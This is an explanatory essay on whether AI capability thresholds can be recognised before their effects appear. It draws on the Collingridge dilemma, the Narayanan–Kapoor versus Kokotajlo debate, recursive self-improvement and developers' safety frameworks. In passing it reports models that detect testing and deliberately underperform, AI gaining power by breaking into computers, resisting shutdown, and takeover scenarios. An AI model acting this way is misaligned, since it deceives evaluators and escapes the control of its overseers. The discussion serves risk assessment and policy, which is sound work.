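# Judging whether an AI capability will have decisive effects before those effects can be observed

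## What is a capability threshold, and why do its effects appear later?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI system at which people expect a large change, either in the world or in the safeguards the system needs. "Capability" means what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same definition but also includes how competently the system does it. Developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and new laws in the European Union and California increasingly require such frameworks.

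Every threshold of this kind combines the claim that a system can do something with the claim that this ability matters. Testers can often check the first claim within weeks, but the second depends on events that may be years away, and the decision about safeguards usually cannot wait for them.

A threshold also has to be defined by a particular ability. In a 2026 essay on the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), Toner points out that serious people said AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. AI systems are strong at some hard tasks and weak at some easy ones, so they meet one definition long before another. Toner advises anyone who expects a "phase change" to name the milestone that will trigger it, such as fully automated AI research, and to explain why.

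A threshold can instead be defined by a change in the world. For AI systems that automate AI research, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes watching the rate of AI progress for a break in its trend. With this approach, no one has to guess whether the ability matters, but the warning comes only after the effect has begun.

### Five stages from training to outcome

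Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, and the model can read the software that controls an electricity substation and find a way to switch the substation off. This capability passes through five stages: it is present in the trained model, testers find it, the company releases the model, many people use it, and the results appear in outcomes such as hours of lost power.

In January nobody knows the model has the ability, because no one can reliably read it off the weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. The evidence is indirect and comes from results on related tasks or the trend across earlier models. An experiment with image generators illustrates how an ability can stay hidden. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), researchers took copies of a model from successive points in its training and asked each for a small blue object, a combination of features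 absent from its training examples. Ordinary prompts failed on the early copies. When the researchers altered the model's internal representations, or used a technique they call overprompting, they got the right picture from copies as early as about 6,000 training steps, much sooner than ordinary prompts worked. The pictures were simple, and the experiment doesn't show how often large language models have hidden abilities of this kind.

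Developers usually train a model further after the main training run. If the model can attack substations only after this further training, it is also unclear whether the ability was "present" in January. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes that further training elicits a capability if it only makes a behaviour that the original model could already reach more reliable, and creates one if it widens the range of behaviours the model can reach. Testers therefore have to search harder for hidden abilities, and test again after each change to the model in case it has created new ones.

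The testers find the ability in April. They cannot test the model on a real grid, so they use a proxy test, a measurable task that stands in for the real-world ability (here, a task on a mock substation in a laboratory). They may also measure uplift, which is how much more a person or team achieves with the AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use. To do that, they give one group of engineers the model and another only the internet, then compare the results.

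Several things can delay this discovery. Testers have to get a model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation, and they may not know the right tools or prompts. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques that people add after the main training. In one case, researchers taught a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, at about 0.1% of the original training cost. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took more than twenty times as much computing power to train. They worked from other people's published results and place little weight on any single estimate, but the results show fairly clearly that a test can miss abilities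 that a cheap addition later brings out. Models can also sometimes tell a test from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability. So although a success on the mock substation shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, a failure may only reflect the testers' methods.

In September, the company may offer the model to a few vetted customers, sell access through an online service, publish the weights for anyone to download, or hold the model back. After a release, usage logs and reports of misuse provide new evidence, though the company holds most of it. The form of release matters as much as the ability. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm they expect from a capability by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a public online service, below 1 for restricted access, and can be above 1 for open weights. These values are illustrative assumptions. Some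 effects can occur without a release, because leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer to the public. The stages can also occur out of order, since users may find in October what the testers missed in April.

Wide use takes longer still. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use, together with the organisational changes it requires. An attacker has to hear of the model, get past its safeguards and reach a real utility's network. A utility that wants to use the same model to repair its software has to approve the purchase, train staff and schedule shutdowns. Surveys and sales figures track the spread, but not what users achieve. Bengio and colleagues estimate that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in daily life, very unevenly spread across countries.

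The outcomes come last. The evidence for them is outage records and insurance claims, which accumulate slowly because attacks on substations are rare. If successful attacks average two a year and occur independently, chance alone will produce four or more in about one year in seven, so a doubling in the first year after release would be only weak evidence of an effect.

### What makes an effect decisive

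A decisive effect is a large and lasting difference between two outcomes:

effect = outcome with the capability − outcome without the capability

The second term is the counterfactual. For misuse of AI, Anterola and colleagues calculate each term from the number of attempts in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. Suppose that without the model there would be 40 attempts on substations a year, of which 5% would succeed, each cutting off 100,000 homes for a day. The total would be 200,000 home-days without power. With the model, there are 120 attempts and 10% succeed, which raises the total to 1.2 million. The model's effect is the difference of one million home-days a year. If utilities repaired their software within months and the total fell back to 200,000, the effect would have been large but too brief to be decisive.

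The outage records will contain only the 1.2 million. Nobody can observe the 200,000, because it is the figure for a year without the model, and that year never happened. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and a standard reference is Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). A textbook chapter, *Problem of causal inference*, illustrates it with a patient named Joyce, who receives the standard treatment and lives another four years. Her doctors never learn that she would have died after one year with the new surgery.

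Medical researchers get around this problem by randomly assigning surgery to some of a large group of patients and comparing the average outcomes of those who had it and those who didn't. An uplift study can do the same with engineers. There is no second group for measuring the effect on a whole society. Analysts can compare countries or firms that adopted the technology at different times, but these also differ in other ways, so analysts can only estimate what would have happened without the technology.

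The size of an effect also depends on whether the comparison is with a world without one particular model or a world without any AI of that kind. Risk assessments often ask about marginal risk, the amount a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up. Each of ten releases may look acceptable compared with the one before, even though the risk after the tenth is much higher than if none had been released. Two people can therefore disagree about an effect merely because they are making different comparisons.

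The word "decisive" has a narrow sense and a broad one. A technical result is decisive in the narrow sense when it settles whether something works, as when the model switches off the mock substation ten times out of ten. A capability is decisive in the broad sense when it changes who wins or how society runs, for example by letting a small state black out a large one's cities or by leading utilities to return to manual switches. The equation above is about the broad sense. A capability can work without clearly deciding the outcome. The atomic bomb plainly worked in July 1945, but historians still argue over how far it decided the end of the war.

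A capability can also be decisive because it closes off later choices. If the company publishes the weights in September and there are thousands of copies by October, no one can recall them. No home has lost power yet, but the company has already made the decision that mattered. The point of no return is the time after which people can no longer do much to change an outcome, even if the outcome comes later. Someone who proposes to wait for evidence of harm assumes that this point has not yet passed.

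### Three causes of doubt

Years afterwards people may still dispute whether a capability had a decisive effect, and they may be disputing quite different things.

The effect may not have happened yet. For example, one milestone Toner lists is AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy or chips. No such system exists, so any argument about its consequences is about a forecast, and collecting better data today would not settle it.

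The effect may also have happened already without anyone being able to measure it. In cybercrime, for example, the FBI's complaint centre recorded losses of 16.6 billion dollars in 2024, from 859,532 complaints. Anterola and colleagues put yearly damage worldwide, including spending on defence, at about 500 billion dollars, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 billion to 1 trillion. If AI added 50 billion dollars a year, three times the losses the FBI recorded, the increase would be too small to detect given that uncertainty. Toner notes a similar worry about economic statistics. Some of those who have thought hardest about advanced AI believe it could transform society without producing startling numbers in those statistics.

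In other cases, the measurement is sound but the cause of the change is disputed. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on research published before December 2025, report no effect of AI on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Even if payroll records proved this decline, they would not show whether employers were replacing junior writers with AI or cutting budgets in a weak market. Distinguishing these explanations requires a comparison with similar workers whom AI does not affect; a more exact count of jobs would not be enough.

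The statement "there is no evidence of an effect" can be true in any of these situations. It counts against a decisive effect only if enough time has passed for one to occur and the available measurements would have detected it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid the harm a technology might cause, people must know about the harm while they can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

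His example was the car. In 1908 its design and use would have been easy to change, but no one could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. The problems are now obvious but hard to fix, because so many other technologies have developed around the car that changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life, and that this same process makes the technology hard to change.

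AI changes when control is lost. A company that runs its model as an online service can modify or withdraw it for every user at once, which no carmaker could do. Once the company publishes the model's weights, it immediately loses much of that control, long before the effects are known. Policymakers face a version of this problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave society exposed.

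Collingridge did not think better prediction would help. He advised people to keep other options open and make decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake shows up quickly and costs little to undo. For the substation model, this might mean a few months with fifty vetted utilities before any wider release. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that such caution takes money and time, and that nobody can decide how much is justified without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, so the advice relies on the prediction it was meant to replace. Croy also denies that the choice is between ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, because people had eighty years of experience with cars.

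Croy's objection seems right, so the question becomes how much people can know at each stage and whether that is enough for the decision they face. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge's own scheme allows for partial knowledge, since experience with similar decisions may help people avoid large mistakes even when they know little about the technology itself. The simplest summary of such experience is a base rate, meaning how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases. If thirty earlier tools for attacking power grids had caused alarm and three had led to serious blackouts, the base rate would be 10%. How useful that figure is for judging the thirty-first tool depends on whether the earlier tools also worked without an expert operating them.

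## Can anyone know that a threshold has been crossed before its effects appear?

When OpenAI released a model called o3 in the spring of 2025, several well-known commentators said it was a kind of AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) took this disagreement as evidence that AGI is not a milestone, since the arrival of anything so momentous ought to be obvious. They concluded that nobody can know when a system is released whether it will transform society, and that people can judge this only in retrospect. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later helped write *AI 2027*, had argued in 2020 that by the time a change shows up in economic data, it may be too late to influence what happens next.

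If both arguments are right, people will learn which capabilities were decisive only when it is too late to use that knowledge, and Collingridge's dilemma cannot be resolved. But both arguments prove less than they appear to.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has four steps:

1. AGI matters because of the effects people expect it to have.
2. Those effects depend on what people build around a system, as well as on what the system can do.
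3. When a company releases a system, most of those surroundings do not exist yet.
4. So nobody can tell at release whether the system will be transformative.

The claim that an AI system's effects depend on its surroundings relies on a distinction between capability and power. Narayanan and Kapoor define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, which is a property of the system. They define power as the ability to change the environment, which depends on what people allow the system to do. They argue that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mixes the two in a description of "powerful AI". Proving an unsolved theorem takes only capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments also require someone to give the system a budget and a laboratory. For the same reason, no AI system, however capable, can do the whole job of a medical researcher unless society lets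 it run large experiments on patients.

The distinction between capability and power is useful, but a model can sometimes gain power without permission, for example by breaking into computers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect business incentives and regulation to keep AI systems under human oversight at any level of capability. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disagrees in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Its members think such controls are valuable while AI systems are about as capable as people, but doubt that the controls would hold against far more capable systems. Separating capability from power does not settle this disagreement about how well the controls work.

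History gives good support to the claim that the surroundings do not exist yet. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread, because firms had to develop products, train workers and reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also points to fields such as criminal justice and insurance, where decisions about individuals still rest mostly on statistical methods that are decades old. The AI Futures Project replies that these are the most cautious users, and that the boldest set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. That figure does not show whether patients do better. The group's stronger example is the AI companies themselves. They face little regulation, know their own models well and already use them for research, so they need hardly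 any new surroundings.

### Three ways to define AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor support their conclusion by sorting the many definitions of AGI into three kinds. They find a serious flaw in each.

Some definitions of AGI refer to a system's impact on the world. In 2018 OpenAI defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that met this definition would certainly matter, but a laboratory test can't show whether a system meets it, because the definition describes the state of the world, including how far firms have reorganised and what the law permits. Narayanan and Kapoor add that no one will know whether the system could do the work even in theory until AI has spread everywhere, because no simulation is messy enough to stand in for real workplaces.

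Other definitions refer to a system's internals, such as whether it understands causes or acquires new skills as people do. Researchers cannot observe these properties directly, so they have to infer them from behaviour. The best-known attempt is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Developers have repeatedly built systems that pass such tests but lack the humanlike properties the tests were meant to reveal. AI's abilities are also so uneven that it may transform society long before it resembles a person in every respect.

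Most definitions refer to behaviour in controlled settings, usually benchmark scores. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Developers can train systems to beat such tests without making the systems useful.

Better methods might reduce the problems with internals and benchmarks, but no method can show that a threshold defined by impact has been crossed before the impact occurs. Benchmarks also become less flawed as the ability being tested becomes more specific. A physics exam is a poor proxy for "most economically valuable work", while an attack on a mock substation is a fairly good proxy for an attack on a real one with the same software. The argument is therefore much stronger against AGI as a single threshold than against thresholds for particular abilities.

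Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they announced plans for a system to detect when AI agents cross "capability thresholds for transformative real-world impacts" in particular fields. They regard these thresholds as necessary for an impact but not always sufficient. If so, a test that brought out a model's full ability could sometimes rule out a transformation in advance, but it could not guarantee one. The guide is more pessimistic than the earlier essay about recognizing AGI. It says people may not know that AGI has been built even afterwards, because the concept is too imprecise.

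### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover Is Not the Day the AI Takes Over*, Kokotajlo (2020) advises people who want to reduce the risk of AI systems taking control from humans to plan around the day they lose most of their ability to reduce that risk. This could come years before any AI system holds political power. In one of his examples, a company keeps an extremely capable system isolated, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe, and rivals who don't believe in the danger are about to release their own. In another, AI persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government will take a warning about AI seriously, although AI is still weak at almost everything else.

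In a companion post, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he considers whether faster growth in world output would give people enough notice. He treats growth and the point of no return as separate effects of AI, each with its own cause and its own delay:

date growth accelerates = date the capabilities behind it appear + their lag

date of the point of no return = date the capabilities behind it appear + their lag

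The point of no return and a noticeable rise in world growth will come at about the same time only if the capabilities that cause them appear at about the same time and take about as long to act, or if one appears later but acts correspondingly faster. Suppose AI that can run factories appears in 2030 and takes eight years to raise world growth noticeably, while AI that can steer a government's decisions appears in 2033 and takes one year to bring about the point of no return. The point of no return then comes in 2034, four years before the rise in growth, even though the economically useful capability appeared first.

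Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect the point of no return to come before faster growth in world output. Raising output means building factories and competing with established firms, which takes years, while political and military campaigns can be quick. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run could be worth it as a political faction's secret adviser, but to replace millions of workers it would have to be cheaper than they are. His argument shows that world output is an unreliable warning sign, though it doesn't establish that the warning will come too late, since he acknowledges that growth might come years before the point of no return.

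One objection in Kokotajlo's post is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a disaster, so some extra growth should come before any disaster. He answers that faster world growth might require AI to automate 30% of the tasks people do, and that by then it could probably do enough to cause at least one point of no return. The 30% is a guess, and his conclusion depends on which tasks those are. He concedes that the market value of leading AI companies would be a better indicator than world output. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that by November 2026 Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of 1.4 trillion dollars in its stock-market launch. But a share price largely reflects what investors expect a company to earn later, so this indicator comes early only because it is a forecast.

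### The conquest precedent

Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a historical example, arguing that peoples outside Europe had largely lost the chance to prevent Western dominance by 1700, well before world output figures changed. By then European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. Yet estimates of world output for that year still lie roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world growth did not really pick up until about 1850. Conquest could also be fast, as in Mexico, which Cortés took in two years.

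The example shows that a vast transfer of power is possible without a rise in world output. It is less convincing about when the point of no return came. In 1700 the Mughal and Qing empires each governed far more people than any state in Europe, and the British did not begin to rule large parts of India until after 1757. For much of Asia, the point of no return may have come later and been partly due to industry. World output was also an especially poor indicator. Anyone counting the population of Mexico after 1519 would have seen a catastrophe within a few years, so a local measure could have given the warning that a global total did not.

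Kokotajlo advises against relying heavily on such analogies. He says that other cases might fit AI as well or better, and that it is unclear what in the history of conquest would correspond to an AI system that departs from its makers' intentions. He claims only that his scenarios would not be wholly out of line with history.

A further objection is that influence fades gradually, so there may be no single day to look for. Kokotajlo grants that the loss could take several years and may already have begun. The point of no return also depends on who is acting and by what means. Once a company has published the weights of the substation model, it can no longer recall them, but utilities can still repair their software until an attack comes. A more modest claim still holds, which is that the ability to change an outcome usually declines before the outcome arrives. Without knowing any date, planners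 can compare what a measure such as a software repair programme would achieve if it began this year with what it would achieve if it began in three years.

### Can people afford to wait?

Both sides agree that economic data will come late. In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and two of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027* published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine *Asterisk*. All five agree that AI will spread fairly gradually until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people. They also agree that the world would not be normal at all if such systems came into use within a decade. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it soon, because they regard it as "a joint property of the system and its environment", which developers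 could reach only through long experience in the real world.

The joint essay grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where participants from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. All the authors thought that AI might soon match experts on most existing benchmarks but still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. If both theories predict much the same for the next few years, events in those years will do little to show which is right. The authors therefore called for measurements that could tell the two futures apart in advance, and said they were working on some.

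Narayanan and Kapoor consider it less dangerous than some others do to find out late that a threshold has been crossed. They see a long chain of causes between a new capability and its effects on society, with many points where people can intervene. They think that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, and that this leaves time to respond when a laboratory discovers an unexpected capability. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they favour resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, over restrictions on what companies may release.

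The AI Futures Project thinks the most important users, namely AI companies, governments and armed forces, will act long before the economy as a whole. *AGI is not a milestone* leaves military AI for later essays, so its argument for slow effects does not cover one of the main routes in Kokotajlo's scenarios.

The AI Futures Project uses the first days of March 2020 to show the danger of waiting for certainty. The economist Tyler Cowen described two camps in the debate over the new coronavirus. One extrapolated from how fast cases were multiplying. The other noted that very bad outcomes are rare and that the world seldom changes quickly. The first camp was right, and governments that waited for proof lost time. A single case cannot show how often such warnings are right, and the AI Futures Project admits that it picked a favourable one. It mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a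 possible example of the opposite error.

Narayanan and Kapoor also support taking some measures before the evidence is available. Repairing the software in substations, for example, is worthwhile whether or not AI systems ever become much more capable. The practical disagreement is over measures with greater downsides, such as holding back a useful model, which are worthwhile only if the danger is real and close. Decisions about these measures depend heavily on how much people can know in advance.

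### Fragile before it breaks

Anyone can tell that a wine glass is fragile before it breaks. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, a property defined by how a thing would behave under certain conditions. The judgement is reliable because the conditions are clear (such as a fall onto a stone floor), the mechanism is well understood (cracks spread easily through a rigid material), and many similar glasses have already broken.

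A glass packed in foam is still fragile, but it survives the fall. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is similar. Capability is like fragility, the effect is like the breakage, and safeguards and institutions are like the packing. Someone can make a good guess about whether the glass will break in the post only after examining both the glass and its packing.

A power that depends on the surroundings may still be knowable beforehand. A key loses its power to open a particular door if the owner changes the lock, even though the key itself stays the same. Yet a locksmith can compare the key with the current lock and tell, before anyone turns it, whether the door will open. Dependence on the environment therefore prevents people from judging an effect in advance only if the relevant part of the environment is unknown or will change before the effect arrives.

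Transforming a whole economy would take decades, and workers, firms and lawmakers would respond to the technology in the meantime, so the conditions that would determine its effects do not exist yet. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of what AI would be like by 2026. They found it "eerily accurate" about the technology but mostly wrong about the direction of its social effects, which Kokotajlo conceded. That is one forecaster's record, but it fits the idea that people understand AI systems better than they understand the society that will use them.

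Some narrower effects can be foreseen because the conditions they depend on already exist. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (2026), Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, including Narayanan, asked an AI agent to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with two errors, only one of which needed a person to step in. The team took this as an early warning that AI could flood the store with spam, and told Apple a month before publishing the result. They could see the danger without waiting for the spam because the store was already open to submissions, and a spammer would need no retrained workforce or new law. However, a single app is a small sample, and the experiment could not show how many people would try or how well Apple's reviewers would cope.

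Testers can make a similar judgement about attacks on software. If they identify the flaw in the substation's program, see which command exploits it and repeat the attack, they can say that any substation with the same program and network connections is vulnerable. The number of blackouts still depends on how many attackers try and how fast utilities make repairs. Persuasion is much less well understood. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. Resolving that disagreement would not show whether persuasive AI could ruin public debate, as in Kokotajlo's example, because no one has a tested account of how changes in individual opinion add up to a political outcome.

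### A mechanism that people only partly understand

The hardest case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build still better ones. According to the subtitle of *AGI is not a milestone*, no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, but the essay allows for an exception here. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a loop would accelerate out of control, because limited computing power, cost and the need for real-world data would slow it. They accept that they could be wrong and that the loop might cause abrupt changes. They therefore consider early warning of it important, and add that definitions of AGI do not provide it.

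In this case there is at least a mechanism to examine. Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring a further improvement *r* times as large, which brings another in turn. One unit of improvement then grows to

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …

which adds up to 1/(1 − *r*) as long as *r* is less than 1. If *r* is 0.2, the total is 1.25, so the loop adds a quarter and dies away. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and improvement continues until something outside the loop stops it, such as a shortage of chips. An epidemic follows a similar rule: it grows when each case infects more than one other person. That rule gave the people who extrapolated in March 2020 better grounds than a mere feeling of alarm.

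Measuring *r* is difficult. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If strength means *r* in this simple model, his estimate puts *r* at about 0.1 to 0.2 today. Naam says he could be wrong and that better data are needed. The model also assumes that *r* stays constant, but it might rise as AI takes over more of the research, or fall as the easy discoveries run out.

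In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published some of the most direct evidence so far, in a study that Anthropic had commissioned. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Salvaggio reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". If the earlier rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, the rate without AI assistance would have been about 1.2. Nobody observed that last figure, and it is the one most open to dispute. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at OpenAI, reports that some sceptics attribute the gains to Anthropic's spending on computing power, which has grown even faster. Even if METR's estimate is right, a doubled rate does not show that the loop can sustain itself.

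Narayanan objects to treating such figures as steps towards an explosion. In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's own measurements, he distinguishes handing tasks to AI from automating a whole process, and both from faster scientific progress. A company can hand a great many tasks to AI without speeding up science. He argues that productivity is visible at once but true progress becomes clear only in retrospect. But he also names a threshold that people could recognise beforehand, which is AI running the entire cycle of improvement with no people in it. He thinks human control can break down at that point, and that regulators would do better to target this closed loop than the amount of computing power or harm.

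An inspector could check for a closed loop without predicting its effects, by finding out who chooses the experiments, who reviews the results and who can stop the work. Most of that information is inside the companies. Anthropic gave METR's staff extensive access for the study, but removed from the public report the evidence that METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors.

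## How do AI developers decide in advance that a threshold has been crossed?

Most of the evidence about a new model stays inside the company that built it, so the company is usually the first to judge that the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written down in advance what counts as crossing one and which safeguards should follow. To apply such a rule, a company needs a description of the dangerous ability and a standard of proof, meaning how sure it must be that the model has the ability. The companies have published much more about the descriptions than about the standard of proof.

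### Which risks get a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to improve AI. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a risk if it meets five criteria:

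1. Plausible: someone can identify a chain of causes by which advanced AI would lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: testers can measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. Net new: without advanced AI, the same people could not bring about the outcome at that scale or cost, for example with the tools of 2021.
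5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to prevent it.

"Net new" needs the least forecasting, since analysts can study what a terrorist group was able to do in 2021. "Plausible" requires analysts to describe a possible future, but not to say how likely it is. "Severe" and "irremediable" require forecasts, such as how many people a new pathogen would infect and how fast health authorities would respond. "Measurable" also requires a forecast, because a test tracks a harm only if models that do well on it would make the harm more likely. Nobody has data to check this for a harm that has never occurred.

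None of the five criteria requires a probability estimate. That is reasonable for deciding what to monitor, since monitoring takes fairly little effort. The criteria also exclude some risks that may be large. For example, OpenAI sets no threshold for an AI system's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown, partly because its account of how that would lead to harm is not yet mature.

Each area OpenAI tracks has a "High" threshold, for abilities that significantly increase an existing danger, and a "Critical" threshold, for abilities that could create a new kind of danger. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. OpenAI has committed to halting further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

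### Help compared with what?

All three companies have a threshold for help with biological weapons. OpenAI's High level covers a model that gives novices (people with only basic relevant training) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) separates existing, or "non-novel", kinds of weapon from new ones. A model crosses the non-novel threshold if it can significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

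For novel weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model can replace scarce experts. It imagines a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. Without the model, this team would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists (a footnote gives "hundreds" as an example) to design and deploy a weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. The model crosses the threshold if it would enable the team to do this without such a specialist.

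A footnote to the word "otherwise" describes a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its own with a world without generative AI. Because these baselines are fixed, developers can track the total added risk even when each of many releases adds only a little.

A fixed baseline gets harder to reconstruct as time passes. Students who have used newer AI throughout their training can't forget what they learned from it, so taking the AI away during an experiment doesn't fully recreate the conditions of 2023.

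The companies may also use a moving baseline when they decide whether to release a model that has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. Anthropic allows such arguments too, but its board and a separate oversight trust must approve any decision in which they play a major part. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry.

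The wordings also differ in how much a forecaster must estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic describe help that a person or team receives, at least part of which an uplift study can measure. Google DeepMind's threshold requires uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so estimating it also requires guessing how many people would try to build a weapon.

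### Ability or effect

For AI research, each company has one threshold based on what a model can do and another based on what happens to the pace of progress.

| | What AI can do | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | Work as a superhuman research scientist | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, within a factor of five of the cost | Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation |
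| Google DeepMind | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |

OpenAI calls superhuman research ability a leading indicator and faster progress a lagging one. At five times the 2024 pace, four months would bring as much progress as twenty months did in 2024, so a company that waited for the lagging indicator would learn very late that the threshold had been crossed. Google DeepMind's wording about progress ("has been used") requires the effect to occur before the threshold is crossed.

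Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" lets a forecast count as a crossing, though Anthropic does not say how confident the forecast must be. The definition also sets two other standards of proof. It must be "plausible" that automation accounts for much of the doubling, but a continuation of the trend must seem "likely" to bring even greater acceleration. Two people with the same data could disagree about any of these words.

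A footnote explains what a doubled rate means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of it go 3 times as far. The yearly gain is

3 × 3 = 9

and two normal years in a row give

9 × 9 = 81.

At double the rate, developers would make two years of progress in one, so the yearly gain would be 81-fold. An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate. The threshold is even harder to reach if growth in the supply of chips does not speed up. Computing power would still grow 3-fold, so methods would have to improve 27-fold in a year, which normally takes three years. Anthropic also warns against treating doubled researcher productivity as doubled progress, since doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

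In July 2026 Anthropic decided how to treat a case that earlier versions had left open, in which progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed in this case, even though AI could be having a very large effect, because there would be a strong argument that the trend would continue and not accelerate. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's November 2026 finding of a doubled rate does not settle whether the threshold has been crossed, since it concerned well-specified tasks and the threshold refers to AI capabilities as a whole.

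### How much harm is severe?

Google DeepMind builds its framework around critical capability levels. To set these levels, its staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm in each area of risk, then work out the minimum abilities a model would need. The company also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment.

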